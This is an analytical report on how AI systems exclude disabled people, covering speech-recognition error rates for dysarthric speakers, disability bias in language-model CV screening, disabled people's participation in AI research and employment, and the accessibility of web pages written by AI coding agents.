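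Suppose a company recruits 20 people with dysarthria, and 16 of them manage to set an alarm by voice. The success rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, runs from about 58% to 92%. If 90% of other users succeed, the company can't tell whether people with dysarthria face a serious problem or none. It would need to test about 250 people to narrow the range to five points either way, and about 250 more for each additional group. Small tests are still useful for finding barriers, though not for measuring them. If a barrier stops one user in three, there is an 87% chance that at least one of five testers will run into it.

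Putting all disabled people into one group gives a larger sample but hides differences between them. Trewin and colleagues give the example of an inaccessible online test, which wouldn't disadvantage wheelchair users but might be impossible for people who can't use a mouse. If 10 out of 100 disabled testers can't use a mouse and only those 10 fail, the group's success rate is still 90%, and the team might put the failures down to chance. Disability also varies in severity and changes over time, so even a well-chosen group may not stay the same between two tests.

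Many people also prefer not to disclose a disability, especially to an employer. Those who do may differ from those who don't, for instance because their impairment is visible anyway. The team then measures the system's performance for people who disclose and counts everybody else as non-disabled. Collecting the information without names only partly solves the problem because, as Trewin and colleagues observe, the only wheelchair user in a neighbourhood is easy to identify.

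Leaving disability out of the data doesn't solve the problem either. A preference for large fonts can reveal a visual impairment, and gaps in employment can reveal an illness. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a paper on AI in hiring, makes the same criticism of systems that omit disability. The system can still treat disabled people differently, but without the data the team can't check whether it does.

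To get around the small numbers, Trewin and colleagues propose checking whether similar individuals get similar results instead of comparing groups. A team could write test cases and decide the right outcome for each in advance, so that even a single case can reveal a fault. A disabled loan applicant with a job should get the same answer as any other applicant with that job and income, even if disability and unemployment are correlated in the data. However, someone has to decide who is similar, and not everyone will see that a four-minute answer through a sign language interpreter may be equivalent to a 90-second spoken one.

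### Interface and use

Interfaces exclude people partly by limiting what they can enter. The column in Communications of the ACM describes a person who had to enter false data because some apps rejected their combination of height, weight and age. A programmer may have added that limit to catch typing errors. The app then stores a wrong height or weight, and any model later trained on the data has one fewer unusual body to learn from. An interface's main function can also be accessible while its settings or its explanations of decisions are not.

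Standard accessibility tests would find many of these faults, but they are less useful when a system works as designed in circumstances its makers did not have in mind. Guo and colleagues describe object-recognition tools that blind people use to learn what is in front of them. These tools are trained mostly on photographs taken by sighted people. Blind people's photographs are more often blurred, badly lit or taken from odd angles, and the tools often make more errors on them. Activity sensors may fail to count wheelchair use as exercise. One participant in the 2018 workshop had a friend who moves their wheelchair backwards by pushing with their feet, and a self-driving car has to recognise this person too.

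How an organisation uses a system can exclude people even when the system hasn't changed. Newman-Griffis and colleagues explain that software for benefits officials should flag too much evidence rather than too little, because it is easier to discard an irrelevant item than to find a missing one. Designers might prefer software for a population health study to flag evidence only when it is very likely to be relevant. If an agency used the health software for benefits claims, the software would miss evidence that applicants need, even though it had passed the tests for its original use.

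Video interviews assessed by software show how much depends on the rules around a system. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) reports the experiences of autistic candidates. A company told one candidate to look into the camera the whole time, and the candidate worried about glancing away. Another had spent more time preparing how to act than what to answer. Some companies offer adjustments, but candidates often have to say they are disabled and ask for them, which many are reluctant to do. These accounts don't establish what the software scored, and the candidates often didn't know.

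*Surveilling Suitability* (2026) examines similar questions with 19 disabled job seekers, nine of whom had completed an AI interview. Studies like these can't show how many people such interviews exclude. Companies could learn more from their records of unfinished applications, although a record that somebody stopped at question two doesn't show why. Trewin and colleagues recommend letting people opt out of interpretation by AI, correct the data about them and dispute a decision. A correction would help a candidate whom software had rated untrustworthy for not making eye contact, but only if the company showed them the rating.

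### Speech recognition: measured error rates

In 2019 there was little data on how well AI systems worked for disabled people. Guo and colleagues listed the disabilities that face recognition, speech, text analysis and other kinds of AI might each handle poorly. They presented these as hypotheses, and researchers have since tested some of them. Some of the clearest results are for speech recognition.

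On 17 and 18 September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial speech services on recordings of eight people with dysarthria. Four of the services were conventional recognisers and four were multimodal language models, which process sound as well as text. They used the services as sold, without adapting them to any speaker.

| Severity of dysarthria | Speakers | Lowest word error rate | Highest word error rate |
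|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

Speech recognisers usually get fewer than 5% of words wrong with typical speech, and most of the services did about as well for the two mildly affected speakers. For the severely affected speakers, every service got more than half the words wrong. The multimodal models did no better than the conventional ones at this level, although a language model might be expected to guess unclear words from context. The multimodal models also sometimes switched into another language. Telling OpenAI's GPT-4o to transcribe word for word lowered its error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%, but similar instructions didn't consistently help Google's Gemini models.

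The average error rate for a severity level is a poor guide to individuals. Averaged over the services, one severely affected speaker had an error rate of 49.3% and another 77.5%. Eight speakers can't represent everyone with dysarthria, and the severity levels came with the recordings, not from a standard clinical assessment. The speakers wore head-mounted microphones, so results in a noisy kitchen might well be worse. The figures are more than a year old, and companies update these services without notice. Still, the gap between 1% and over 50% is too large for these limitations to explain.

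### CV screening by language models

The evidence on hiring is more mixed. Employers discriminated against disabled people before they had AI. Trewin and colleagues cite a field experiment in which mentioning a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome in a cover letter led to 26% fewer positive responses, although neither was likely to affect the work. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could easily have picked up the same prejudice.

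*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) appears to be the first study to measure such bias. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues took the CV of a disabled computer science student and made a stronger version by adding four items related to disability, including a leadership award and a scholarship. They then asked GPT-4, at the time the model behind ChatGPT's paid version, to rank the two for a real research job. GPT-4 put the stronger CV first in only 15 of 60 trials. It did so in five of ten trials when the added items concerned blindness, one of ten for deafness and none for autism. Its explanations often described the candidate's research as narrow, although both CVs listed the same research.

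Instructions to avoid ableism and apply principles of disability justice raised the total to 37 of 60. For deafness, the result rose from one to nine out of ten, but it stayed at two for depression and reached only three for autism. A team that tested only the deaf candidate might have concluded that the instructions solved the problem. The study used one CV and one job, and ten trials per condition are too few to rank disabilities reliably.

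Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) later tested more models on far more cases in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, imitating application forms that ask candidates about disability. They gave a model three candidates with the same name, sex, race and qualifications. One disclosed a current or past disability, one reported none, and one declined to answer. Across about 102,000 samples and 16 occupations, all five models most often picked the candidate without a disability. Declining to answer didn't protect candidates, and GPT-4o mini picked those who declined even less often than those who disclosed a disability. When the researchers asked for reasons, one model's response was that a candidate without a disability "may be more confident and self-assured".

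One weakness of this design is that the model had to choose someone, even though the candidates were equally good. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of ethnicity, examined such forced choices in 41,717 paired comparisons of CVs. One group seemed to be picked at 39% of the other's rate, but the format and order of the CVs caused the gap, not real bias. Kamruzzaman and Kim shuffled the order, and all five models preferred non-disabled candidates, so an artefact probably doesn't explain the whole result. Because the test has the model break ties rather than choose among people with different qualifications, it shows the direction of the bias better than it shows how many disabled applicants would lose an interview.

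Neither hiring study covers the strongest models of 2026, and some of the newest tests leave out disability. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 29,808 versions of CVs for two sexes and six ethnic groups and gave them to five models. The models estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Such tests rely largely on names and titles, and a name doesn't show that someone is deaf. Researchers could use awards or memberships to indicate disability, as Glazko and colleagues did, but they would have to choose among many impairments. The size of the problem hardly justifies the omission, since Keita and colleagues themselves cite a meta-analysis of hiring experiments that found discrimination against disabled candidates at least as severe as that against ethnic minorities.

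### Generated text and images

In 2023, Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues at Penn State University tested public tools for sentiment analysis, which sort text into positive and negative, and for detecting toxic comments. Fetzer (2023) reports in *Trained AI models exhibit learned disability bias, IST researchers say* that all of them were biased. They tended to rate a sentence as negative or toxic just because it contained a word such as "blind". A website that used these scores to filter comments could have hidden what blind people wrote about their lives.

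Phutane and colleagues found that four common tools for detecting toxic or harmful text missed harm to disabled job candidates. They had six language models write 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. Some candidates were blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, and the researchers also varied gender, nationality and caste. They looked for eight kinds of harm, such as doubting a disabled candidate's competence or valuing them mainly as a symbol of diversity. At least one appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about candidates with no stated identity. In one conversation, a manager wonders how a blind woman would control a classroom. The four tools flagged none of the conversations.

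The two results are compatible, because a tool can react to the word "blind" and still miss a polite but condescending remark. The studies used different texts, so the later one doesn't show that the earlier bias has gone.

The 99.7% figure should be treated with some caution. The prompt deliberately drew attention to the candidate's identity, and the comparison rests on a single profile and 60 conversations. Oddly, 43.3% of these conversations contained a harm even though no disability was involved. This may be partly because a language model did most of the labelling. Some categories are also broad. For example, the remark that people can be just as productive with the right tools counts as harmful. The study measured what the models wrote, not whom an employer would hire. Even so, the gap is large, and doubts about a blind teacher's competence are clearly harmful if a recruiter reads them.

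Bias can also affect the advice AI systems give disabled users. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) compared answers to the same requests with and without a statement that the user was autistic, and found that they differed. In interviews, the researchers showed autistic people examples, including two replies to the same request for relationship advice, and asked whether they would disclose their autism to an AI system and how a disclosure should shape its advice. Whether different advice amounts to exclusion probably depends on the person. Some autistic people may welcome advice that allows for their needs, while others may see it as a reason not to disclose their autism.

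There seems to be less evidence on images. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* cites a 2024 study in which generative AI tended to portray autistic people as angry or sad and doing solitary activities. If a team without autistic members used such images to illustrate its typical user, the stereotype could influence the next system's goals.

### Which causes a task list can catch

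Routine checks, including some of the data checks that Dainow and Brey already prescribe, would have revealed many of these faults. Most such checks still rely on the team's own knowledge for one decision.

| Cause of exclusion | Task that could catch it | Knowledge the task doesn't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Missing people in the data | Count records by impairment and severity | Which impairments affect this kind of data |
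| Cleaning that deletes unusual records | Log deletions and review a sample by hand | Whether a strange recording is noise or a person speaking |
| Prejudiced labels | Have several people label the same records | Whether the raters share a false assumption |
| A good average | Report scores and numbers of people by group | Which groups to form, and whom to recruit |
| Inaccessible interface | Test against accessibility guidelines | Barriers that the guidelines don't yet cover |
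| Rules around a system | Offer another way to apply, without asking for a reason | Whether people can use the alternative and trust it |
| A wrong goal | Ask whom the goal could disadvantage | That the goal and the disability conflict |

The tasks work best where a team has to count or compare something. An engineer who has never met a person with dysarthria can still record how many files a cleaning script deleted, and refuse to approve a speech recogniser that nobody has tested on atypical speech. For such tasks, a written rule may be more reliable than a disabled colleague, who can be absent or overruled because of a deadline.

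A wrong goal is much harder to catch with these checks. "Does the goal disadvantage anyone?" is a good question, but engineers who believe that recovery means walking will honestly answer no. The other checks then measure how well the system meets that goal. Better data or a fairer sample would only make the software more accurate at predicting who will walk. To notice the problem, the team would have to involve, or at least think of, a patient who wants to go back to work when it chooses what to predict.

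## How many disabled people take part in making AI

Teams that build AI for healthcare rarely hear from disabled patients. Kaboré, Bayani and colleagues (2026), in *Contribution of artificial intelligence research to the development of inclusive applications*, reviewed 93 studies of AI and disability and found only six that involved disabled people in the research. Disabled people also seem to hold few AI jobs. In a UK survey, employers put the share of AI roles held by disabled people at about 1%. Both figures are uncertain, because the first depends on what counts as involvement and the second on who discloses a disability.

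### Six health studies out of 93

Kaboré and colleagues searched four databases (Embase, Medline, Web of Science and CINAHL) for health-related work published in English or French from January 2015 to May 2025. The search returned 4,233 records. After removing 413 duplicates, three reviewers screened 3,820 records by title and abstract, read 201 articles in full and kept 93. They had decided in advance which signs of inclusion to look for, such as co-design, diverse samples and attempts to reduce bias.

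About 60% of the studies mentioned equity. Twelve (13%) took a concrete step toward it, such as adapting a tool for a vulnerable group or ensuring that the sample was diverse, though the review cites only ten of the twelve. Six (6.5%) used participatory approaches, a term Kaboré and colleagues apply to usability testing and validation with users as well as co-design.

*Brain-Computer Interface Coupled to a Robotic Hand Orthosis for Stroke Patients’ Neurorehabilitation* (Cantillo-Negrete, Carino-Escobar and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Mexico of a robotic hand device with ten stroke patients who had severe impairment of one arm. Each had a month of conventional therapy and a month with the device, which picks up brain signals when a patient tries to move the paralysed hand and then opens and closes the fingers. After the last session with the device, the patients filled in two standard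 questionnaires, in which they reported a moderate mental workload and rated the device's usability as excellent. Their answers could improve a later version, but the engineers had already designed this one and tested it in earlier studies.

The other Mexican study is harder to describe as participation. In *DS-CNN*, Moreno Escobar, Morales Matamoros and colleagues (2023) trained software to recognise the emotions of children with Down syndrome during therapy with dolphins. The training data came from the children and consisted of 1,445 facial images and, later, brain recordings. Kaboré and colleagues credit the study with user-centred validation. But its stated objectives were to compare existing methods, establish the theory, define the process and analyse the results, none of which involves asking the children or their families anything.

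A project in Fiji designed a system that people with severely limited mobility can control with their tongue. Kaboré and colleagues include it because it explicitly prioritised accessibility, which a team could do without consulting any disabled people. In the United States, researchers added measures of children's everyday communication and literacy skills to a model that diagnoses language disorders, to make it more accurate.

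Two of the six studies examined AI systems that other people had built. A Canadian team assessed how clear and inclusive ChatGPT's information about dementia was. In a follow-up, *Content and Quality of ChatGPT as a Source of Dementia Information*, Dosso, Kailley and colleagues (2024) took questions from the websites of dementia organisations and scored the answers with a validated evaluation tool. People with dementia may well have prompted some of those questions, but the method doesn't require their participation. *Prevalence of bias against neurodivergence-related terms in artificial intelligence language models* (2024) tested 11 encoders, which turn text into numbers a computer can compare. The sentence "I have autism" had a stronger negative association than "I am a bank robber". This test of word associations provides useful evidence of bias but doesn't need participants.

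Only one of the six clearly asked disabled people what they thought of a system, and the review describes no case of co-design. The 6.5% figure is therefore probably too high as a measure of disabled people's influence over design.

The figure may be too low if it is read as a count of all consultation. Kaboré and colleagues left out conference proceedings, reports, theses and work in other languages, and they warn that this may have led them to underestimate participation. Leaving out proceedings matters because computing researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Some teams may also have talked to patients without mentioning it in an article about accuracy.

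The 6.5% is also a poor guide to AI products in general, because in 72% of the studies the AI predicted something clinical or behavioural, such as how a patient's dementia would progress. Patients don't operate a model that reads brain scans, so its makers have no interface to test with them, but patients could still have a view on which outcome the model should predict. The review doesn't analyse changes over time, so it can't show whether participation is becoming more common.

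### What other reviews count as taking part

Accessibility researchers involve disabled people far more often, at least as study participants. In *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?*, Mack, McDonnell and colleagues (2021) analyzed 506 papers on accessible technology of all kinds, not only AI, published from 2010 to 2019 at two computing conferences, CHI and ASSETS. Of the 477 papers with a user study, 430 included disabled or older participants. Only 49 were presented as participatory design or co-design, and 47 of those included disabled or older people.

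Disabled or older people took part in 85% of the papers if participation means being in a study, and in 9% if it means helping to design something. The 9% relies on researchers' own labels. Mack and colleagues found projects with a single design session and one with as many as 20, and some researchers used the label for testing a prototype as it evolved.

The studies were usually small, with a median of 13 disabled or older participants. The median was 28 for deaf and hard-of-hearing people and nine for autistic people. A few studies had more than 1,000 participants, many of them recruited online.

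Researchers also consulted some disabled people much more than others. More than 43% of the accessibility papers were about people who are blind or have low vision, while 9% were about cognitive impairments and 3% about intellectual or developmental disabilities. Medical AI has almost the reverse emphasis. About half of the 93 studies in Kaboré and colleagues' review dealt with conditions such as dementia, dyslexia and intellectual disability, and fewer than a tenth with sight or hearing.

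Accessibility researchers used co-design more often than usual when they worked with people with cognitive, intellectual or developmental disabilities, in a little over a fifth of the papers. But they also relied more on proxies, such as a therapist or parent who answers on the disabled person's behalf. About 17% of the papers on cognitive impairment and 21% of those on intellectual or developmental disabilities used proxies, compared with 8% of all user studies. Most of the studies that used proxies also included disabled participants. In one, staff told the researchers what each participant was interested in, because some participants had difficulty speaking. A proxy can make a study easier for the participants, but the researchers may learn what the proxy considers important rather than what the participants do.

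Reviews of datasets count people as participants if they supplied data, which is the weakest sense of participation. *Sharing Practices for Datasets Related to Accessibility and Aging* (2021) covers datasets that researchers collected from disabled and older people, such as photographs taken by blind users, videos of Deaf signers and sensor recordings of how people with Parkinson's disease walk. A blind woman whose photographs are in a shared dataset may never learn which products use them.

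*Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (2022), a meta-analysis of who appears in such datasets, gives the example of an AI system for diagnosing autism. More varied data could make its diagnoses fairer. But if the system gave medical institutions more power to decide who gets a diagnosis, autistic people might be no better off, and counting contributors wouldn't reveal this.

### Disabled people in technology and AI jobs

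Disabled people made up 11% of technology specialists in the UK and 16% of the whole workforce in 2022 data, according to *Nearly 90,000 disabled people are missing from tech industry says professional body*. BCS, the country's professional body for IT, based these figures on the Labour Force Survey, a large official household survey.

BCS's *Disability and IT employment* counts 270,000 disabled IT specialists in 2023, 66,000 fewer than if IT had the same share of disabled workers as the rest of the economy. It gives disabled people's share as 17% among IT specialists and 13% among all workers, but these percentages are almost certainly swapped, because it also describes IT as lagging behind.

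The 2022 data implied a shortfall of 88,000 disabled specialists, according to ITPro's *Thousands of disabled people 'missing' from tech workforce*, so the 2023 figure was 25% lower. Companies may have hired more disabled people, but some people already working in IT may also have become disabled or more willing to report a disability, and survey estimates fluctuate.

BCS's *Disability key findings* puts disabled IT specialists' pay in 2023 at £21 an hour, compared with £24 for their non-disabled colleagues. Their unemployment rate was 3.0%, against 1.9% for IT specialists as a whole. One possible cause of the pay gap is that disabled specialists are less likely to hold the senior posts where people decide what to build and when to release it.

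There is much less information about AI. In the *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), which the UK government commissioned from the consultancy Gardiner & Theobald, only 7% of the organisations that responded employed anyone with a "registered" disability in an AI role.

| Group | Share who are disabled | Share of all UK workers, per same source | Who supplied the information |
|---|---|---|---|
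| IT specialists, 2022 (BCS) | 11% | 16% | Households |
| IT specialists, 2023 (BCS) | 13% | 17% | Households |
| AI roles, 2025 (Gardiner & Theobald) | Just over 1% | 13% | Employers |
| Senior AI roles, 2025 (Gardiner & Theobald) | 1% | 13% | Employers |

AI and IT recruit many of the same people, so it would be surprising if AI firms really employed disabled people at less than a tenth of the rate in IT generally. The survey's design probably accounts for part of the gap. The consultancy contacted 3,940 organisations and 119 (3%) replied. Firms chose whether to take part, and almost half had fewer than ten employees. If 7% of the 119 employed a disabled person in an AI role, the finding rests on about eight firms. The survey also found that 93% of firms had no disabled people in any AI role but only 87% had none in a senior AI role, which is hard to reconcile unless some firms skipped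 one of the questions.

The small size of the firms does not fully explain the result. If 13% of AI staff were disabled, about half of firms with five AI staff would have no disabled AI staff by chance, which is far below 93%.

The word "registered" may have lowered the count further. The UK abolished its general register of disabled workers in the 1990s, so employers may have been unsure whom to include. The survey counted neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or ADHD, separately. They held 9% of senior AI roles, and 40% of firms employed at least one in an AI role. Many neurodivergent people consider themselves disabled, though many others do not. Counting all of them as disabled would have raised the disabled share of senior roles from 1% to 9% or 10%.

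Figures for researchers are even vaguer. *WIP* (Tadimalla, Figard and Song, 2024), a work-in-progress paper on teaching about disability and AI, cites a figure that less than 10% of researchers and academic scientists are disabled, "with even fewer in AI development", but gives no number for AI. It also reports that about 21% of students in higher education have a disability. The gap may arise because disabled students leave the path to a research career, or because they stop mentioning their disability once they apply for jobs.

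None of these sources shows how many disabled people are on AI design teams. The consultancy's survey counts any job with AI as a core part as an AI role, which includes people who use AI tools all day but don't build them. A fifth of the organisations only used or bought systems that others had developed. A company-wide diversity figure would not show the number either, because it counts a disabled accountant the same way as a disabled engineer who can delay a release.

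Even these indirect figures may become scarcer, because employers that lose interest in diversity will probably measure it less. Tech Talent Charter warned in *Diversity in Tech 2024* (2024), a report with chapters on disability and neurodiversity in UK technology firms, that progress on diversity was at risk.

### Why the count depends on who asks

Employers can report only the disabilities their staff disclose. NHS England (2025) publishes unusually detailed figures, which show that in March 2024, 5.7% of staff at NHS trusts had declared a disability in their electronic staff record and 14.3% had not declared either way. If everyone who had not declared were disabled, the true share would be 20%. It could be higher still, since some people who answered "no" may have a disability they prefer to keep private or do not think of as one.

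Technology companies that rely on voluntary declarations face the same uncertainty, because people with epilepsy, depression or dyslexia can often hide their condition from colleagues. *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI “Power Users”*, a paper on neurodivergent people who use generative AI heavily, reports that many mask their traits at work because disclosure can lead to discrimination. They disclose mainly in online communities where they feel safe, or to chatbots. Employers' figures will therefore tend to understate the number of disabled staff and overstate the proportion whose impairments are visible.

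Counts also depend on how a survey defines disability. Someone with well-controlled diabetes might count as disabled in a survey about long-term health conditions but not in one about registered disabilities. People's answers can also change when their health hasn't, for instance when an employer offers adjustments that make disclosure worthwhile. If the disabled share of a company's staff rises from 4% to 7% after it introduces flexible hours, the increase may come from existing staff disclosing disabilities rather than from new hires.

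A design team can still learn from a colleague with a hidden disability. An engineer with undisclosed hearing loss will notice missing captions and can ask for them as a general improvement. But the engineer will find it harder to persuade the team about a less familiar barrier without being able to explain how they know about it. The team may also assume that none of its members are disabled, and so treat disabled users as people quite unlike themselves.

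### What proportional hiring would achieve

If 16% of an AI company's staff were disabled and the company assigned people to teams at random, each team member would have a 0.84 chance of not being disabled. For a team of eight, the chance that nobody is disabled would be:

0.84⁸ ≈ 0.25

About a quarter of eight-person teams would still have no disabled member. The table gives this figure for other shares, along with the team size needed for a 90% chance of including at least one person from the group.

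| Group | Share of staff | Eight-person teams with nobody from the group | Team size for a 90% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people, in proportion to the population | 16% | 25% | 14 |
| Disabled people, at the 2023 share in UK IT | 13% | 33% | 17 |
| Disabled people, at the reported share in UK AI roles | 1% | 92% | 230 |
| People with a condition that affects one in 100 | 1% | 92% | 230 |
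| People with dysarthria, at 170 in 100,000 | 0.17% | 99% | About 1,350 |

If the UK survey is right about AI roles, proportional hiring would reduce the share of teams with no disabled member from 92% to 25%. The reduction would be smaller if the true share of disabled people in AI roles is already close to the 13% in IT, because a third of teams would then have no disabled member now.

Companies do not assign people to teams at random. In a company with 50 teams of eight, where 64 employees (16%) are disabled, random assignment would leave about 12 teams with no disabled member. If five of the teams work on accessibility and half of their members are disabled, spreading the remaining 44 disabled employees randomly across the other 45 teams would leave about 16 of those teams with none. Concentrating disabled staff in accessibility teams may be good for the products those teams work on,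 but it leaves fewer disabled people on other teams to question, for example, the goals of a recruitment tool.

Hiring does much less to represent people with any particular condition. The companies whose speech recognisers got more than half the words wrong for people with severe dysarthria could hire proportionally and still have no such person on the relevant team. At the general population's rate, a company of 400 people has about an even chance of employing nobody with dysarthria. Even if it employs someone, that person might work in sales or have only slightly slurred speech. The company would almost always have to look beyond its own staff to learn how its recogniser fails for people with severe dysarthria.

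## What product teams do when no disabled person is involved

A company with no suitable disabled person on its staff can consult disabled people outside it. It can also use a substitute, such as a checklist, a fictional user or a language model simulating a disabled user, or release the product without doing either. Its choice depends largely on whether anyone at the company is responsible for noticing that disabled people are not involved.

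Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, interviewed 25 people who develop generative AI at one large software company, including data scientists, product managers, user-experience researchers and safety analysts. Seven were disabled, 16 were not and two preferred not to say. Each described up to three projects in an hour-long interview. Some had worked on products that nobody had tested with disabled people.

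The interviews show how a company overlooks disabled users but not how often. The researchers advertised partly in accessibility discussion groups and chose the 25 participants from 81 volunteers to cover a range of roles. One participant had signed up to say that the company needed to do better. The researchers usually spoke to only one person per team, so in most cases they had no colleague's account to compare. They also worked for the company. The paper doesn't name it, but five of the six authors list Google as their affiliation. Working there probably helped them understand its procedures, but people may hold back when colleagues interview them.

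### Problems that nobody owns

The company has separate guidelines for accessibility and for "responsible AI", which covers harms such as unsafe or prejudiced output. The accessibility guidelines are detailed, but they cover screens, buttons and text, not model output. Each product team generally checks its own work against them. A central team usually reviews products for responsible AI, using more general guidelines that were changing at the time of the interviews.

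Some faults don't clearly belong under either accessibility or responsible AI rules. One manager had tested an image generator that portrayed disabled people as an angry old man in a wheelchair. An accessibility review could pass that product because its buttons work. A responsible AI review could also miss the stereotype, because a safety analyst said their tests covered gender, race and religion and "never focused on disability". Another analyst reviewed software for detecting people in images, which a team had tested across gender, skin tone and age. When the analyst asked whether the team had also tested it on people with bodily differences, the team seemed confused by the question.

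Accessibility and responsible AI rules can also contradict each other. One team wanted blind users to be able to ask questions about an image, but responsible AI policy required a filter that blocks sexual content. Blind users would therefore get no description of sexual images that sighted users could see. The analyst who raised the problem thought accessibility should take priority. Each rule is reasonable by itself, and the conflict appears only when someone considers the effect on blind users.

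Even when staff agreed that something was wrong, they disputed who should fix it. One manager compared an accessibility problem to a "hot potato" passed between teams. Generative AI makes this worse because a product team often builds on a model that another team controls. A research engineer found that an early model over-represented wheelchair users and people with cerebral palsy, and traced this to specific training data. He never tried to change the data because doing so was complicated.

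Data about disabled users was scarce, and staff sometimes discarded it. One data scientist had unintelligible speech recordings, which a colleague said most likely came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this, and nobody had a plan for such recordings, so the data scientist left them out.

Recruiting disabled people was hard even for staff who wanted to. One team aimed for 10% of participants to be disabled, or two people in a study of 20. Another team saw that an image model portrayed people with limb differences badly and considered consulting them, but couldn't find a group even within the company. A researcher who wanted to study employees' use of assistive technology needed approval under rules meant to protect participants. Approval took so long that the team had moved on to other priorities by the time it arrived.

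Without such studies, staff learned about barriers by chance. A researcher taking a sign language class by video found that a feature cropping the picture to the face cut off the signers' hands. A data scientist pointed out that people with speech disabilities probably couldn't use a conversational voice product or report the problem through it.

Much of the work on accessibility was voluntary. One manager noticed that a new product's requirements didn't mention accessibility, added it, and spent six months reminding colleagues until the company found some resources for the role. Other employees volunteered to probe models for faults, and a network of disabled employees collected feedback and took it to senior managers. Disabled staff influenced products, but partly through work outside their official roles. Such work can stop when one person leaves, and participants had already lost expert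 contacts to layoffs and reorganisations.

Participants asked for checklists and clearer procedures, which ethics by design offers. But one of the company's voice products had no captions even though the accessibility rules required them, and people panicked when they realised. The manager who described this blamed the lack of anyone overseeing accessibility. Dainow and Brey advise naming the people responsible for each task, which would probably have helped more here than another checklist item.

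### What accessibility guidelines cover

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the most widely used checklist. They set testable criteria for features such as text contrast, keyboard use and form labels. Free software can check many of these criteria within minutes, so even a team without disabled members should catch problems like unlabelled buttons.

However, the GAAD Foundation, which runs *AIMAC*, a benchmark for the accessibility of web pages written by AI, warns that automated checks miss problems with keyboard navigation, how a page flows through a screen reader, and everyday usability. A person can test for some of these problems by checking a page against the guidelines by hand, but that takes longer and requires skill.

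Moharana and colleagues also point out that WCAG gives no guidance on making a model's output accessible, or on preventing stereotypes of disabled people in it. A chatbot could therefore have correctly labelled buttons and still give a long, tangled answer that someone with a cognitive disability can't follow, or misdescribe a photograph to a blind user.

Even for ordinary apps, the guidelines cover only part of what users encounter. *ScreenAudit* (2025) uses a language model to explore a mobile app through a screen reader and report errors. Its developers expected the WCAG text to help the model, but general accessibility guidance gave better results. The approach is sensible because the model receives what the screen reader announces, so it doesn't have to guess how the app would sound to a blind person, though it may still misjudge which announcements would confuse someone.

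### Interfaces written by AI

AI models now write much of the code for new products. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that they seldom apply accessibility guidelines fully when no one asks them to, though in principle they could, having learned from a lot of text about accessibility.

AIMAC, which the GAAD Foundation launched in May 2025, has AI models build 28 kinds of web page from prompts that don't mention accessibility, then counts the accessibility faults with an automated checker. In the January 2026 edition, 37 models produced an average of 385 faults each, or about 14 per page. Low-contrast text accounted for 83% of the faults and links without text for 11%. The best model, GPT 5.2 Pro, scored the equivalent of two or three low-contrast elements on a typical page. Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came last, behind a smaller model from Google's previous generation.

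Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report* had similar results ("a11y" is short for accessibility). Eight models given no accessibility instructions produced 1,280 samples, of which 12% passed. The best model's pass rate was 25%.

These benchmarks test single pages, but coding agents now build whole websites. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026), Huq, Haider and colleagues had three agents, running four recent models, build 90 course catalogues, meal planners and travel journals. Automated checkers inspected each site while a script performed tasks such as creating recipes or opening course materials. All 90 sites had contrast failures, and the average site had 80 faulty elements. On 27 of the 30 meal planners, some form fields lacked a reliable label, so a blind person could reach a field without being told what to type. On 25 of the 30 travel journals, charts were poorly described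 for screen readers.

The agents spent nearly half of their actions on verification, and 80 of the 90 sites passed every functional test. But none of the agents ran a check specifically for accessibility, although they mentioned accessibility in 39 of the 81 cases where Huq and colleagues could read their reasoning. Choosing a higher level of reasoning effort made no significant difference.

Human developers set a low standard for comparison. According to AIMAC, 95% of the top million websites fail basic accessibility checks, and earlier studies cited by Huq and colleagues found that models write slightly more accessible code than people do. Models also seem to avoid some common human mistakes, such as leaving out text descriptions for images, which affects 56% of popular home pages but isn't among the six most frequent faults in AIMAC. AI's effect on the number of bad interfaces is therefore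 a bigger worry than the quality of its code, because people who have never heard of accessibility can now publish many more of them.

Microsoft reports that the best set of written instructions raised the pass rate by 48.5 percentage points, and a "skill", a file of guidance that an agent consults for a particular kind of task, raised it by up to 88 points. Huq and colleagues got smaller gains on whole websites. A general accessibility skill raised the average score of 24 sites from 88 to 92 out of 100, but the share of features that worked fell from 97% to 78%. A skill for checking contrast cut the share of elements with poor contrast from 12.5% to 4% and broke far fewer features. Someone still has to install these skills, and almost all the popular ones Huq and colleagues examined run only when a user asks for them.

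Some repairs created new barriers. Agents using the general skill wrote longer hidden labels for screen readers, and these labels no longer matched the visible text. Somebody who controls a computer by voice says the words on the button, which may not respond if its hidden label is different. An engineer testing only with a screen reader could think the longer labels were an improvement.

A site's score says little about whether a particular person can use it. Huq and colleagues calculated it like this:

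score = 100 × (1 − (share of elements with a fault + share of criteria breached) / 2)

Suppose a site has 200 elements and the tools check 30 criteria. If the only fault is an unlabeled "submit" button, the site scores about 98, but a blind user may be unable to submit anything.

Three blind testers also tried three of the sites. On a travel journal, the checkers flagged 25 elements and the testers reported two or three problems each. On a meal planner, the checkers flagged 15 elements and the testers reported ten, seven and five problems. One likely reason is that the checkers flag poor contrast, which doesn't affect someone who listens to the page but can be a serious barrier for someone with low vision. Adding the general skill reduced the number of problems the testers reported across the three sites from 38 to 32. Three people and three sites are too few to establish how large the gap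 is, but the automated count was clearly a poor guide to the testers' difficulties.

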